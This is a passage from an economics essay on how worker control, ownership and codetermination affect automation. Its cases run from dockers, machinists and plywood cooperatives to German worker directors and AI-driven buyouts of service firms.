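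In this case, control affected the pace of automation as well as how the gains were divided. The Los Angeles Times, which had no printers' union, was using a computer to prepare type in the early 1960s, more than a decade before New York's two largest papers won the freedom to automate fully. But New York's printers could only veto the purchase of equipment and had no part in designing it, unlike the Scandinavian graphic workers who later joined the UTOPIA project.

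### The 1960 dock agreement

Dockers on the US West Coast sold their control over their work while employers still needed them. At the time, ships carried most goods as separate boxes, sacks and bales, which gangs of dockers moved in slings and stacked by hand. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, had won limits on the weight of sling loads and minimum gang sizes. Some rules required dockers to handle the same cargo more than once on its way to the ship.

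In October 1960 the union agreed with the employers' group, the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), to give up many of these restrictions. PMA's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers introduce labor-saving devices, end repeated handling and choose the size of loads for new kinds of cargo or new methods, within safe limits. If the two sides couldn't agree on how many people a new method needed, the employer's number applied until the grievance procedure settled the matter. Dockers had to keep working during disputes unless there was a genuine danger to health or safety.

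The union kept some protections. Employers could use machines to raise output but could not impose an onerous workload on an individual docker, and some dock work was still reserved for union members. A basic gang for general cargo had at least eight people, plus a boss in some ports. If the gang had to move cargo by hand, the employer usually had to add two people for unloading and four for loading. This rule protected dockers from heavy work, but it also gave employers a reason to mechanize, because they could then use the smaller gang.

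In return, employers promised to pay $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years. With the $1.5 million they had already set aside, the fund came to $29 million. One part guaranteed minimum weekly pay, later set at 35 hours' worth, if new methods reduced the available work, but not if trade fell. The other part paid retirement and similar benefits. A docker who retired at 65 after 25 years of service could receive $7,920 on top of a pension.

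Only dockers and clerks who were already fully registered qualified for the fund. This excluded casual workers, people who joined the trade later, and partly registered dockers, known as "B men," who got work after the fully registered men had taken their pick. The excluded workers were the most likely to go without work if a ship needed fewer hands.

The expected job losses did not come at once. Trade grew during the 1960s, partly because of military cargo for the Vietnam War, and the pay guarantee went unused. In 1966 the fully registered men divided the money set aside for it, getting around $1,200 each. Containers, large metal boxes that a crane can move straight from ship to truck, then changed the work far more than the earlier machinery had. In 1971 about 15,000 dockers went on strike for a total of 134 days, mainly over mechanized freight. The number of dockers later fell even as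 the ports handled much more cargo.

This agreement fits the earlier sections' example of a veto combined with bargaining well. The dockers accepted machines they might otherwise have obstructed, and employers compensated them. But the two sides agreed on a fixed sum before anyone knew how much labor containers would save, so the employers kept any larger gain until the next contract. Dockers who remained did well in the long run. Full-time registered members, a group that excludes casual workers, earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to PMA's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025).

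Giving up control sped up mechanization and gave existing members a share of the gains, but it did little to preserve jobs for people who had not yet joined. Freeman finds in *Working-Class New York* that the city's unions, including those of printers and dockers, similarly had some success in protecting members' jobs but less in keeping such jobs for the next generation.

### Two ways to program a machine tool

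For machinists, the dispute was about the design of the machine itself. A machinist using a milling machine moves a piece of metal against a spinning cutter and decides the order, depth and speed of the cuts. After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways to make a machine repeat these movements automatically.

With record-playback, a machinist programmed the machine by making the first part by hand while it recorded its own movements on magnetic tape. Someone then clamped a new piece of metal in place and played the tape, and motors repeated the movements.

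Before a numerically controlled machine cut any metal, a programmer, usually in an office, used the engineering drawing to choose the cuts and work out the cutter's position at each step. The programmer or a computer turned these positions into numbers, and a clerk punched them into a tape. An electronic controller read the tape and drove the motors, while sensors checked whether the machine had reached the right place.

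The calculations could be laborious even for a simple shape. To cut a disk with a radius of 50 millimeters using a cutter with a radius of 5 millimeters, the center of the cutter has to travel around a circle with a radius of 55 millimeters. If the controller can move the cutter only in straight lines, the programmer needs about 165 short moves to keep the path within a hundredth of a millimeter of that circle.

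The inventor John Parsons arrived at numerical control while working on the curved shapes of helicopter rotor blades. The US Air Force paid for its development, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a numerically controlled milling machine in 1952. The Air Force later bought such machines for its contractors and funded a computer language for programming them, while record-playback never had a comparable customer.

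### Noble and his critics

The historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that managers preferred numerical control partly because it promised to move decisions from the shop floor to the office. A machinist who records a tape can decide how fast to work and can withhold knowledge, whereas a programmer on the salaried staff is closer to management. Noble thought that military funding and engineers' enthusiasm for formal, mathematical methods also favored numerical control.

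Noble relied on interviews, company records and MIT's archives. General Electric and other firms had built working record-playback machines but did little to sell them. Managers and trade magazines openly praised numerical control for reducing employers' dependence on skilled machinists. Noble also described an experiment at a General Electric plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, that began in the late 1960s and gave operators of numerically controlled machines more responsibility for running their section. By his account, the work went well, but management ended the experiment because it threatened managers' authority.

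Critics put more weight on what the Air Force needed. New aircraft had large parts with complicated curves, which manufacturers cut from solid metal to save weight. A machinist could not accurately guide a cutter along several axes at once by hand, so a recording of the machinist's movements would have reproduced the errors. Engineers could also correct a numerical program without making the part again, and send it to another factory. J. Francis Reintjes, who had directed the MIT laboratory, described the technology's development in *Numerical Control* (1991) largely as an effort to solve such technical problems.

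The technical explanation is strong for aircraft parts but weaker for ordinary machine shops, which made many simpler parts that a good machinist could have recorded. Even there, managers' desire for control may not have been decisive. Once the Air Force had paid to develop numerical control and created a market for it, suppliers had good reason to improve it rather than start again with record-playback. Noble's evidence shows that some managers wanted power over the shop floor, but not how many would have bought record-playback if it had received the same military support.

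If Noble is even partly right, this is the clearest of the three cases in which control affected the design of the machine. But managers and the military had that control, so the case shows what machinists may have lost but not what they would have built. Researchers in Manchester later tried to find out by designing a human-centered lathe.

### Who wrote the programs

Employers still needed skilled machinists after adopting numerical control. Early programs contained mistakes, cutters wore down and metal varied in hardness, so operators had to watch the work and often adjusted the speed by hand. In the 1970s manufacturers began to build small computers into the machines. With computer numerical control, an operator could write or correct a program at the machine, and employers had to decide whether to allow it.

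Arndt Sorge and colleagues compared matched factories in Britain and West Germany for *Microelectronics and Manpower in Manufacturing* (1983). With similar equipment, British firms more often left programming to a separate office, while German firms involved operators and foremen more. Germany's apprenticeships gave shop-floor workers broad technical training, and German managers were used to relying on it. In both countries, operators were more likely to program in small factories and where each job involved only a few parts, because sending every change to an office would have been slow.

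Maryellen Kelley's *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990) found similar variety in a 1987 survey of about 1,000 American plants. In most plants with programmable machines, production workers wrote at least some of the programs. This was most common in small plants. Evidently, not all managers used the technology to separate planning from manual work, although that was possible in every plant.

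Kelley also found that workers in unionized plants were less likely to write programs. American union contracts often divided work into narrow job categories, and employers could keep programming outside the union by assigning it to salaried staff. So a union could win machinists higher pay and still leave them with less control over the machine than machinists had in a small non-union shop.

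## What worker-owned firms do with machines

Members of a worker cooperative own the machines, elect the board and can replace the manager, so they can choose which technology to buy, whereas printers, dockers and machinists bargained over machines that someone else owned. Plywood cooperatives in the US Pacific Northwest, which made 40 to 50 percent of the region's plywood between 1968 and 1986, used the same machines as their competitors.

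### The same lathes

Craig and Pencavel (1995), in *Participation and Productivity*, compared 34 plywood mills in Washington state: 7 cooperatives, 19 conventional mills with a union and 8 without one. They found no meaningful difference among the three groups in the age of the machines or the methods of production. Edward Greenberg, whose survey of the mills they cite, reported that cooperative members did the same mind-numbing work as employees elsewhere. The cooperatives recorded more accidents. Members may have reported injuries more readily because they had fewer supervisors, but another researcher concluded that safety had a very low priority in the cooperatives.

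Ownership did change how people organized the work. A conventional mill typically used six or seven supervisors per shift, while a cooperative used one or two. When one cooperative became a conventional firm, it quadrupled its number of supervisors. Cooperative members were more willing to leave their stations to fix a problem elsewhere. Nearly all of them earned the same hourly wage, while the best-paid workers in the unionized mills earned about two and a half times as much as the worst-paid.

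After adjusting for the year and type of product, Craig and Pencavel's estimates imply that the cooperatives also made about 43 percent more plywood or veneer per log than the non-union mills, and put about twice as many hours of work into each log. But the unionized mills, which had outside owners, also made about 21 percent more per log than the non-union mills and used about 80 percent more hours, so worker ownership can't fully explain the cooperatives' results.

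The cooperatives produced an estimated 13 to 15 percent more than the non-union mills with the same labor, logs and machinery, but the difference is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Craig and Pencavel also measured machinery crudely, by the length of each mill's largest lathe, and their estimates oddly imply that a longer lathe reduces output.

The plywood mills are strong evidence that worker-owners don't automatically find a more pleasant or safer way to make something, but weaker evidence about what worker-owners would do with a real choice. Plywood technology was simple and did not change during the study, and workers picked up most of the skills quickly on the job. No single mill was large enough to give equipment makers much reason to design a different lathe for it.

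### Capital per worker

Studies that span many industries can't compare machines one by one, so economists usually compare the value of equipment and buildings per worker. *Productivity, Capital and Labor in Labor-Managed and Conventional Firms* (Fakhfakh, Pérotin and Gago, 2011) makes this comparison for about 7,000 French firms a year, some 500 of them cooperatives. One of its two datasets covers seven industries, including construction and services, from 1987 to 1990, and the other covers four manufacturing industries from 1989 to 1996. All the firms in the main comparisons had at least 20 employees.

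In most industries, capital per worker did not differ significantly between cooperatives and conventional firms. Where it did, conventional firms had more. The cooperatives' total capital grew at least as fast as conventional firms' in every industry, which counts against the old prediction that worker-owners will take money out of the firm instead of investing it. Productivity was similar or higher in the cooperatives. In the most careful estimates, cooperatives with the same inputs as conventional firms produced 18 percent more in the paper and wood industry and 7 percent more in printing and publishing. There was no significant difference in the other two industries.

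Fakhfakh and colleagues also conclude that cooperatives and conventional firms use different technologies. They use "technology" to mean the statistical relationship between a firm's inputs and its output, so the difference could lie in effort, teamwork or supervision even if the machines are identical. In six of the eleven industry comparisons, they estimate that conventional firms would produce more with their existing labor and capital if they used them as cooperatives do.

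Capital per worker is also a poor guide to automation. Suppose a workshop has ten people and $500,000 of equipment, or $50,000 per person. If it buys a $100,000 robot and lays off two people, it has $600,000 of equipment for eight people. If it keeps everyone and buys $250,000 of better hand tools, it has $750,000 for ten. Both choices raise capital per worker to $75,000, although the first replaces workers and the second augments them. The French result rules out a large, general shortage of equipment in cooperatives, but it provides little evidence about what the equipment does.

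Capital per worker varied more among Italian cooperatives than among conventional firms. Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi (2006) compared the two between 1982 and 1994 in *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms*. After allowing for industry, they found that larger proportions of cooperatives had either very little capital per worker or a great deal.

Italian tax law makes the firms at the low end hard to interpret. A cooperative could be exempt from all taxes on its profits and other income if labor made up at least 60 percent of its costs, excluding raw materials. The threshold fell to 50 percent in 1992. If a cooperative spent 60 on labor and 40 on other costs, a machine that cut the labor bill to 50 without raising other costs would lower labor's share to 56 percent. Before 1992, the cooperative would have lost its full exemption. Some members may have kept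 labor-intensive methods to keep the exemption rather than to protect jobs.

### Firms that workers bought

Worker buyouts let researchers compare the same firm before and after its employees own it. In *Buying Out the Means of Production*, Benveniste (2026) studies Italian firms whose employees bought the business, usually because it was in trouble and the owners wanted to leave. He matched 93 buyouts with 326 conventional firms that had similar pay, size and hiring and also restructured in the same year, but kept outside owners.

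Assets per worker fell by about 21 percent relative to the comparison firms, and value added per worker (sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services) rose by 14 percent. Neither change was statistically significant. Only 34 of the buyouts had financial accounts, so the study could easily have missed a real fall in investment and is not strong evidence that the new owners invested as much as before.

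The changes in pay and management were clearer. Base pay fell by about 9 percent, though profit shares may have made up the difference. Pay fell by nearly 13 percent near the top of the firm, compared with 3.5 percent near the bottom. The share of firms with no managers rose by 15 percentage points. If firms automate the tasks with the highest rents, as Acemoglu and Restrepo argue, this flatter pay may also leave a cooperative with fewer obvious tasks to automate.

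### Pay falls before jobs do

Cooperatives differ most clearly from other firms in what they do when business turns bad. Craig and Pencavel studied this in *The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives* (1992), using a slightly larger sample of 41 plywood mills. Plywood prices swung widely, and no mill could influence them. The table gives their estimates of the effects of a 10 percent price rise. A price fall has the opposite effects.

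| Type of mill | Hourly pay | Hours per worker | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | +9.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% |
| Conventional, with union | +1.9% | +3.7% | +7.0% |
| Conventional, no union | −0.2% | +7.3% | +6.1% |

The non-union figures come from only nine mills and are imprecise, but the contrast between cooperatives and unionized mills is large. Pencavel and colleagues found a similar but smaller contrast in Italy. When a firm's sales were 10 percent above trend, pay rose by about 1 percent in cooperatives and 0.3 to 0.5 percent in conventional firms. Employment rose by about 2.5 percent in cooperatives and almost 4 percent in conventional firms.

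This fits the earlier example of a worker who brings in 100, earns 80 and could earn 60 elsewhere. If a slump cuts the 100 to 70, an outside owner who has to pay 80 loses money and lays the worker off. A worker-owner stays, because taking home 70 is still better than earning 60 elsewhere.

Members who share a pay cut when prices fall keep one another in work until business recovers, but when a machine permanently takes over a member's job, there is no recovery to wait for. French and Italian members who leave generally get back only the money they put in, which may be much less than their place in the firm is worth. In Dow's theory, a majority could then profit by replacing a colleague with a machine. The stable employment suggests that members rarely do this, but none of these studies followed what happened to members after a particular machine arrived.

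### Members and hired workers

Most cooperatives also employ people who are not members, and members have less reason to protect those jobs. In the same example, members would automate a non-member's task at any cost below 80, as an outside owner would, but would automate their own tasks only at a cost below 60. Pencavel and colleagues report that Italian cooperatives were more likely to lay off non-members when business was bad.

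Some worker-owned organizations object to hiring outsiders, which could make them automate sooner than other firms. The best-known case is the kibbutz, an Israeli collective community whose members traditionally shared their income and regarded hired labor as exploitation. Kibbutz factories reportedly adopted industrial robots early so that they could expand without hiring. Suppose a factory has extra work worth 100 and no one free to do it. A conventional firm would hire someone for 80 rather than buy a machine for 90, but a kibbutz that refuses to hire would buy the machine because the work would otherwise go undone.

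Members also had little to fear from robots, because in a traditional kibbutz someone whose job disappeared kept the same share of the community's income and moved to other work. If the reports are right, worker ownership sped up automation because it protected members rather than their particular jobs. The people who lost out were outsiders whom the factory might otherwise have hired. But the early interest in robots could also be explained by a shortage of workers, which small communities would have faced whatever their principles, or by the cheap credit available to many kibbutzim until the mid-1980s.

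Mondragon, a group of cooperatives based in Spain's Basque Country, protects members in a similar way by moving them between firms. The group has about 80,000 workers, according to *Promote Ownership by Workers for Economic Recovery (POWER) Act* (Levine, 2024), a study for the state of California. Some of its cooperatives also make automation equipment. Danobat makes machine tools, and Fagor Automation makes the electronic controllers for numerically controlled ones, the technology that worried American machinists. Owning their firms has not stopped these workers from selling machines that can replace workers elsewhere.

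The failure of a related cooperative, the appliance maker Fagor Electrodomésticos, tested Mondragon's protection in 2013. Fagor had borrowed heavily and bought a large French competitor, and then Spain's housing crash cut demand for its appliances. The other cooperatives eventually refused to lend it more money, and it filed for insolvency with about 5,600 employees worldwide. Mondragon arranged jobs in other cooperatives or early retirement for most of the nearly 2,000 Basque members, though those who kept working still lost the savings they had invested in Fagor. Employees of the foreign subsidiaries were not members and had no claim to these jobs or to early retirement.

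Fagor's failure suggests that a cooperative needs other jobs to offer displaced members if it is to automate without abandoning them. A group with many firms can offer those jobs, which a single plywood mill could not do. Fagor failed because of debt and weak sales, so its failure is not evidence about how members respond to machines.

### Why worker ownership is rare

Italy has one of the largest cooperative sectors, yet its 17,857 worker cooperatives employed only 3 percent of private-sector workers in 2021, according to the 2025 version of Benveniste's *Buying Out the Means of Production*. It reports 364 worker cooperatives in the US, with 6,734 workers, less than 0.01 percent of the workforce.

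Money is the most obvious obstacle. A plywood cooperative raised most of its capital from its own members, and in the 1980s a share in one of the most profitable mills cost more than $80,000. Banks lent readily for short-term needs, but for longer loans they usually wanted a mortgage on the mill or a limit on members' pay. Cooperatives were also unfamiliar borrowers. A study of the mills' finances warned bankers that they might have to explain a loan to a meeting of all the owners, because the manager often couldn't approve it alone.

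Rules written for other firms add to the problem. Levine reports that California caps most members' investment at $1,000 and that federal small-business loans require a single owner's signature, though a cooperative has no single owner. Levine also finds that many workers, lenders and retiring business owners know little about worker ownership.

The Italian figures suggest that the cost of capital is not always the barrier. In 1982, the typical cooperative in Pencavel and colleagues' sample had yearly capital costs of 19.7 percent of its capital's value, counting interest, taxes and wear, compared with 18 percent for the typical conventional firm. By 1994, the figure was 14.6 percent for both. However, the sample came from banks' records of their larger and more reliable borrowers, so it would leave out cooperatives that couldn't get a loan.

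Even workers who can afford a share may not want one, because buying it ties their savings and their wages to the same firm. Plywood workers who bought into a mill often put most of their household's wealth into it. Craig and Pencavel found that the mills' shares sold for much less than the extra income they brought. They think the most plausible reason for the low prices is that the mills had difficulty raising capital.

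Successful cooperatives face a different problem, because members can gain by replacing departing members with hired employees. Suppose ten members each bring in 100 and take home 100. If one retires and the others hire an employee for 80, the nine remaining members share 920 and get about 102 each. If eight retire and employees replace them all, the last two members become ordinary employers and get 180 each, before subtracting what the firm paid for the retirees' shares.

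This happened at Olympia Veneer, the first plywood cooperative, which workers founded in 1921. It bought out departing members for decades, and only a few of its workers were still shareholders when they sold it to the United States Plywood Corporation in 1954. French law makes both steps less attractive. A cooperative must pay at least a quarter of its profit to all employees, including non-members, and members can't take the value of its collective reserves for themselves by selling the firm.

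AI could ease the shortage of capital, at least for cooperatives that do office work. A design cooperative can pay for an AI model based on usage, without collateral, whereas a mill has to borrow to buy a lathe. If such cooperatives still used AI differently from their competitors, expensive borrowing would be a less convincing explanation for the difference. The studies of cooperatives described here can't test this, because even Benveniste's data end in 2021, before AI chatbots came into wide use.

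### Which firms become cooperatives

The obstacles also create a selection effect in every comparison between cooperatives and other firms, because they help determine which workers and kinds of business end up in cooperatives.

In Pencavel and colleagues' matched sample of Italian firms, 77 percent of the conventional firms were manufacturers in 1982, compared with 16 percent of the cooperatives. Construction accounted for 37 percent of the cooperatives and 7 percent of the conventional firms. An unadjusted comparison of their equipment would therefore mostly compare factories with building sites. The authors adjusted only for broad industry categories, and firms within one category, such as bricklayers and bridge builders, may still need different machines.

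Craig and Pencavel had less of this problem because the mills they studied all made plywood or veneer in one region. They also argue that productivity had little to do with which mills became cooperatives. Groups of workers copied Olympia Veneer's early success, mostly in the decade after the Second World War, and sometimes took over old mills that private owners no longer wanted. None of the cooperatives in the study began during the period it covers. That makes it less likely that workers had picked the most promising mills, but it also means the study includes only cooperatives that had lasted for years.

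Benveniste's results depend heavily on which firms are compared. When he compared cooperatives with other Italian firms in the same industry, province and year, value added per worker was 29.6 percent lower in the cooperatives. Among the matched buyouts, he estimated that it was 14 percent higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. Selection probably explains part of this reversal, but the two comparisons also cover different cooperatives. The first includes many kinds of established cooperatives, while the second covers only firms that workers had bought and for which he could find a good match.

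Workers still select themselves into a cooperative formed through a buyout. Many left shortly before or after the sale, perhaps because taking part meant investing their severance pay or unemployment benefits. Employment fell by about 36 percent relative to the comparison firms in the following year, then recovered as the cooperatives hired. Those who stayed had accepted an unusual financial risk, and they may have been more attached to the firm or had fewer alternatives than those who left. Either could affect which machines they would accept.

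## What happens when control of a firm changes

Some laws give workers a say in certain firms but not in very similar ones. Comparing these firms avoids much of the selection effect that complicates studies of cooperatives and worker buyouts. Takeovers by outside investors are harder to interpret, but they can show what happens to jobs when owners tighten their control.

### Worker directors in Germany

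German stock corporations have two boards. The executive board runs the company, while the supervisory board appoints and monitors the executives and can dismiss them. Many company charters also require the supervisory board to approve large investments. From 1952, nearly all stock corporations, however small, had to let workers elect at least a third of the supervisory board. A reform ended this requirement for companies that incorporated after August 10, 1994, unless they had more than 500 employees. Older companies had to keep their worker directors permanently.

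Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (*Labor in the Boardroom*, 2019) compared stock corporations that incorporated in the two years before the reform with those that did so in the two years after. Because the first group is also slightly older, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform didn't affect, and subtracted that difference. For example, if older stock corporations paid 3 percent more than younger ones, and older limited liability companies paid 1 percent more than younger ones, the estimated effect of worker directors would be 2 percent. Owners don't seem to have delayed incorporating to avoid the rule.

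Worker directors had no detectable effect on pay. The estimates range from 0.4 to 2.3 percent after allowing for differences in who worked at each firm, and the simplest comparison rules out an effect above 4 percent. Firms with worker directors also shared no more of their success with employees than other firms did. In both groups, a firm with 10 percent more value added per worker paid only about 0.7 percent more.

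The results for capital were more surprising, because the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling had predicted in 1979 that codetermination of this kind would discourage investment. Suppose a machine costs 100 and will bring in 120. Once the firm has paid for it, workers with more power might win a quarter of the 120 in higher pay. An owner who expects to be left with only 90 won't buy the machine. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

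Jäger and colleagues found no sign that worker directors reduce investment. They estimate that firms with worker directors had 56 to 80 percent more fixed assets per worker, but the estimates are so imprecise that the true difference could be close to zero. Worker directors may favor investment because it ties the company to its existing plants. Another possibility is that managers like to build larger firms, and worker directors help them keep money in the business that shareholders would rather receive as dividends.

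Fixed assets include buildings and patents as well as machines, and the study doesn't show whether the machines replaced or assisted people. Employment was slightly higher in the firms with worker directors, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of about a fifth. In a November 2019 draft, Jäger and colleagues had stronger evidence against replacement. Worker directors appeared to shift employment toward skilled workers and to raise the share of sales that firms produced in-house to about 16 percentage points above the comparison group's 43 percent. In the 2020 version, which used a smaller sample, the effect on in-house production was closer to zero and there was no clear change in skills.

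### Finland, Norway and France

Other countries introduced similar rights at different times and for firms of different sizes. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) studies Finland's 1991 law. *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) uses Norwegian records from 2004 to 2014, and *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) examines a 2015 French law.

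| Country | Firms covered | Effect on pay | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Stock corporations from before the 1994 reform | None detected | More capital per worker, imprecisely estimated |
| Finland | 150 or more employees | Up about 2 percent, barely significant | Output per worker up about 7 percent, fewer layoffs |
| Norway | 30 or more employees | None detected | Little or no change in firms' performance |
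| France | 1,000 or more employees | Generally none | Fewer departures and fixed-term contracts, no harm to performance |

In the Norwegian study, workers at firms with worker directors had better pay and more protection when business was bad because those firms were larger and more unionized. Workers who moved to a firm with worker directors gained about 4 percent in pay relative to former colleagues who moved between firms without them. If a firm's value added fell by 10 percent, pay fell by 0.2 percent in firms with worker directors and 0.9 percent in the others. But pay did not jump at 30 employees, where workers gain the right to elect directors and many more firms have them.

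In that version, Blandhol and colleagues found no sign that firms stayed small to avoid the law. Their revised paper, *Who Benefits from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?*, nevertheless includes such avoidance in its model. If some firms stay below 30 employees for this reason, firms on either side of the cutoff are less comparable than they seem.

Finnish workers gained the least formal power but had some of the clearest benefits. The law let each firm negotiate an arrangement with its workers, and most chose an advisory council. If they couldn't agree, workers could elect a fifth of the members of either a board or a management group, whichever the firm chose. Worker representatives told Harju and colleagues that their role was to improve communication and that they had no direct power over decisions. Even so, the yearly share of workers who lost their jobs and became unemployed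 or left the workforce fell by about 2 percentage points, or 14 percent. Finland was in a severe recession, so the representatives may have helped firms and workers agree on alternatives to layoffs. The study does not show whether they would have the same effect when automation, rather than a recession, threatens jobs.

*Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, Jäger and Schoefer's (2026) overview of this research, describes codetermination as a moderate institution. With Shakked Noy, they examined ten national reforms in European democracies and found no significant effect on wage growth, productivity growth or labor's share of income, although the estimates are imprecise. They suggest that many European workplaces already consult workers informally, and that national bargaining and labor laws already deal with some of the problems worker directors might address.

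Their other explanation matters more for AI. Worker directors are almost always a minority, so shareholders can outvote them. *Labor empowerment in corporate boards* (Harnay, Manseri and Rebérioux, 2025) found that French employee directors also have limited access to the committees that do much of a board's work. The small effects are therefore evidence about what happens when workers have a voice in the boardroom, and much weaker evidence about what they would do with a majority of the votes or a veto over particular machines.

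### Robots and workplace representation

Workers may have more influence over technology through a union or works council at their own workplace. In Germany, for example, works councils share decisions on working hours and the monitoring of employees.

In *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023) analyzed a 2019 survey of managers at more than 20,000 European workplaces. About a quarter of the workplaces had some official form of employee representation, 7 percent used robots, and 45 percent used software to analyze data and improve production or services. After adjusting for country, industry, size and several other differences, they found that workplaces with employee representation were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots, about a fifth of the average rate, and 3.8 points more likely to use the software.

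If employers were buying robots to weaken organized workers, past strikes might help explain the link between worker representation and robot use, but they did not. The link was stronger where employers and unions set wages centrally, which suggests that it doesn't come from local representatives pushing up pay. It largely disappeared once the analysis accounted for how much influence representatives had over matters such as training and the organization of work. The link was especially strong in industries with a lot of unpleasant, physically demanding work, which workers may be glad to hand over to robots.

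These are correlations, as Belloc and colleagues stressed in an earlier draft covering 28 countries, *Robots and Worker Voice* (2020). A manager who trusts employees may both welcome a works council and invest heavily in new equipment. Workers may also form a council because they hear that robots are coming. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations from an effect of representation, and adjusting for size and industry doesn't remove unmeasured differences in management.

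Italy offers a better test because workers there gain the right to set up a representative body once their firm has more than 15 employees. Belloc and colleagues compared firms just above and below that size. Representation had no significant effect on robot purchases but raised purchases of advanced digital tools by 6 percentage points. Firms above the cutoff also trained workers more and changed their production processes more often, with no sign of more departures or less hiring. The results varied with the type of technology and the statistical method. Other Italian employment rules also start to apply around this size. The economists tried to account for those rules, but they could still explain part of the difference.

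More technology isn't necessarily better for the people using it. *Contested Transparency* (Burdin, Dughera and colleagues, 2023) found that European workplaces with employee representation were also more likely to use digital monitoring. The survey questions on robots and data software record only whether a workplace used them, so a robot that lifts heavy parts for a welder counts the same as one that replaces the welder.

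Findings from Germany are also more mixed than the European averages suggest. Belloc and colleagues cite Sabrina Genz and coauthors, who found that plants with works councils used less digital technology, except where many employees did physically demanding jobs. They also cite Wolfgang Dauth and coauthors, who found that robots displaced fewer workers in highly unionized parts of Germany because firms retrained people and gave them other tasks. Unions can therefore affect what happens to workers after a firm installs robots, even when they have little effect on whether it buys them.

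### How higher pay can encourage automation

If the employer still chooses the equipment, organized workers can also speed up automation by raising wages. In the earlier example, a worker earns 80 and could earn 60 elsewhere. If a union raises the wage to 90, an outside owner will now buy a machine that costs 85, while a worker-owner would still refuse it.

Belloc and colleagues describe a study by Giorgio Presidente that fits this pattern. It found that industries in countries with more strikes later adopted more robots, particularly where equipment was expensive and hard to resell. Strikes can stop such equipment from earning money, so employers have more reason to depend on fewer workers. But Presidente compared industries rather than employers, so his results don't necessarily contradict the weaker link with strikes in the workplace survey.

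Higher wages also affect what engineers invent. In *Induced Automation Innovation*, Hemous, Olsen and colleagues (2025) identified machinery patents that involved automation. They estimated the wages paid by each inventing firm's customers by combining wages in 41 countries with how much the firm depended on each market. When wages for low-skilled workers rose in a firm's main markets, the firm patented more automation technology but not more machinery of other kinds.

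The response was large. A 2022 version of the study, *Induced Automation*, estimated that a 1 percent rise in low-skilled wages led to 2 to 5 percent more automation patents. It also found that Germany's Hartz reforms, which loosened labor rules and cut support for many unemployed people in the early 2000s, reduced automation innovation.

This is some of the most direct evidence in the debate about which tools get invented, and it gives unions a reason for caution, because higher pay across an industry might create a bigger market for machines that replace its workers. Machine makers respond to wages whatever their cause, so a labor shortage or a higher minimum wage could have the same effect. The study covers machinery and low-skilled workers. The University of Zurich's summary, *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, reports that the economists want more research on whether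 high-skilled wages have influenced AI.

Bargaining over wages alone can increase employers' incentive to replace workers with machines. Workers who want both higher pay and less replacement may therefore need some say over equipment or over what its makers develop.

### Private-equity buyouts

In a private-equity buyout, an investment firm buys a company, usually borrowing much of the money, and plans to sell it within several years. The previous owners were often investors too, but the new ones tend to supervise managers more closely and give them stronger financial incentives. A manager who had avoided a difficult reorganization may now have to carry it out.

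Olsson and Tåg (2017), in *Private Equity, Layoffs, and Job Polarization*, followed workers in Swedish firms before and after buyouts. On average, buyouts did not raise workers' risk of unemployment, but they doubled it for workers in less productive firms who did routine or easily offshored tasks. Olsson and Tåg argue that the new owners pushed managers to use automation and offshoring that were already available.

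Replacing one outside owner with another can therefore affect which jobs survive, even if neither gives workers any control. The result also complicates the simple example in which every outside owner automates as soon as a machine costs less than the wage, since some evidently don't until someone puts pressure on their managers. However, private-equity firms choose which companies to buy and may prefer ones that are ready for reorganization. The job losses also include offshoring, so they don't measure how many jobs machines took over.

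Other employees can benefit from the same investment. In *Private Equity and Workers' Career Paths*, Agrawal and Tambe (2016) traced people's careers through online résumés and found that employees of companies bought by private-equity firms later had longer periods of employment and higher long-run pay, especially if information technology was changing their kind of work. They suggest that the new owners invested in software and that employees learned skills they could take to other employers. People who post résumés online may have better prospects than those who don't, so these gains may not extend to the whole workforce.

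The two studies are compatible. If a company installs software that processes orders, a clerk who used to type them in may lose their job, while a planner learns to forecast demand with the new data. Investors have no particular reason to prefer either outcome, as long as the software raises the company's sale price.

### Buying service firms to automate them

Some investors now buy companies specifically to introduce AI. In October 2025 TechCrunch reported that the venture capital firm General Catalyst had set aside $1.5 billion to create companies that develop AI software for particular service industries and then buy established firms, along with their customers. One of these companies, Titan, received $74 million to build tools for firms that manage other businesses' computer systems. It then bought one of those firms, RFA.

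In trials, Titan's software reportedly automated 38 percent of the typical tasks in such a firm. That figure counts tasks rather than jobs, and it comes from people with money in the project. If the tasks took 38 percent of everyone's time, a firm with 100 employees could serve the same customers with 62. It could also keep all 100 and serve about 61 percent more customers, if it could find them. The same technology would allow either option, and the owner would choose. General Catalyst plans to use the higher profits to buy more firms, so it could expand without hiring as many people as its competitors.

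TechCrunch also pointed out that service quality may fall if the new owner lays off too many of the experienced staff who catch AI's mistakes, but that profits may not rise as much as investors expect if the owner keeps enough people to check everything.

AI developers are becoming part-owners of such businesses as well. In December 2025 OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings, which buys and runs accounting and computer-services companies, and agreed to have its researchers and engineers work with them. The arrangement gives OpenAI a claim on the income of firms that use its models and a close view of how their employees work. OpenAI could use what it learns to build better assistants for accountants or to automate more of accounting. In Cullen and colleagues' theory, records of the accountants' work would strengthen the owners in future pay negotiations in either case.

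Researchers could eventually use these purchases to test whether ownership affects how AI changes jobs, by comparing accounting firms that AI investors bought with similar firms that remained accountant-owned partnerships but could buy the same software. They would need to follow employees who left, because a firm that automates work and then buys competitors may report more employees even as the number of accountants in the industry falls.

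### How on-board computers changed who owned trucks

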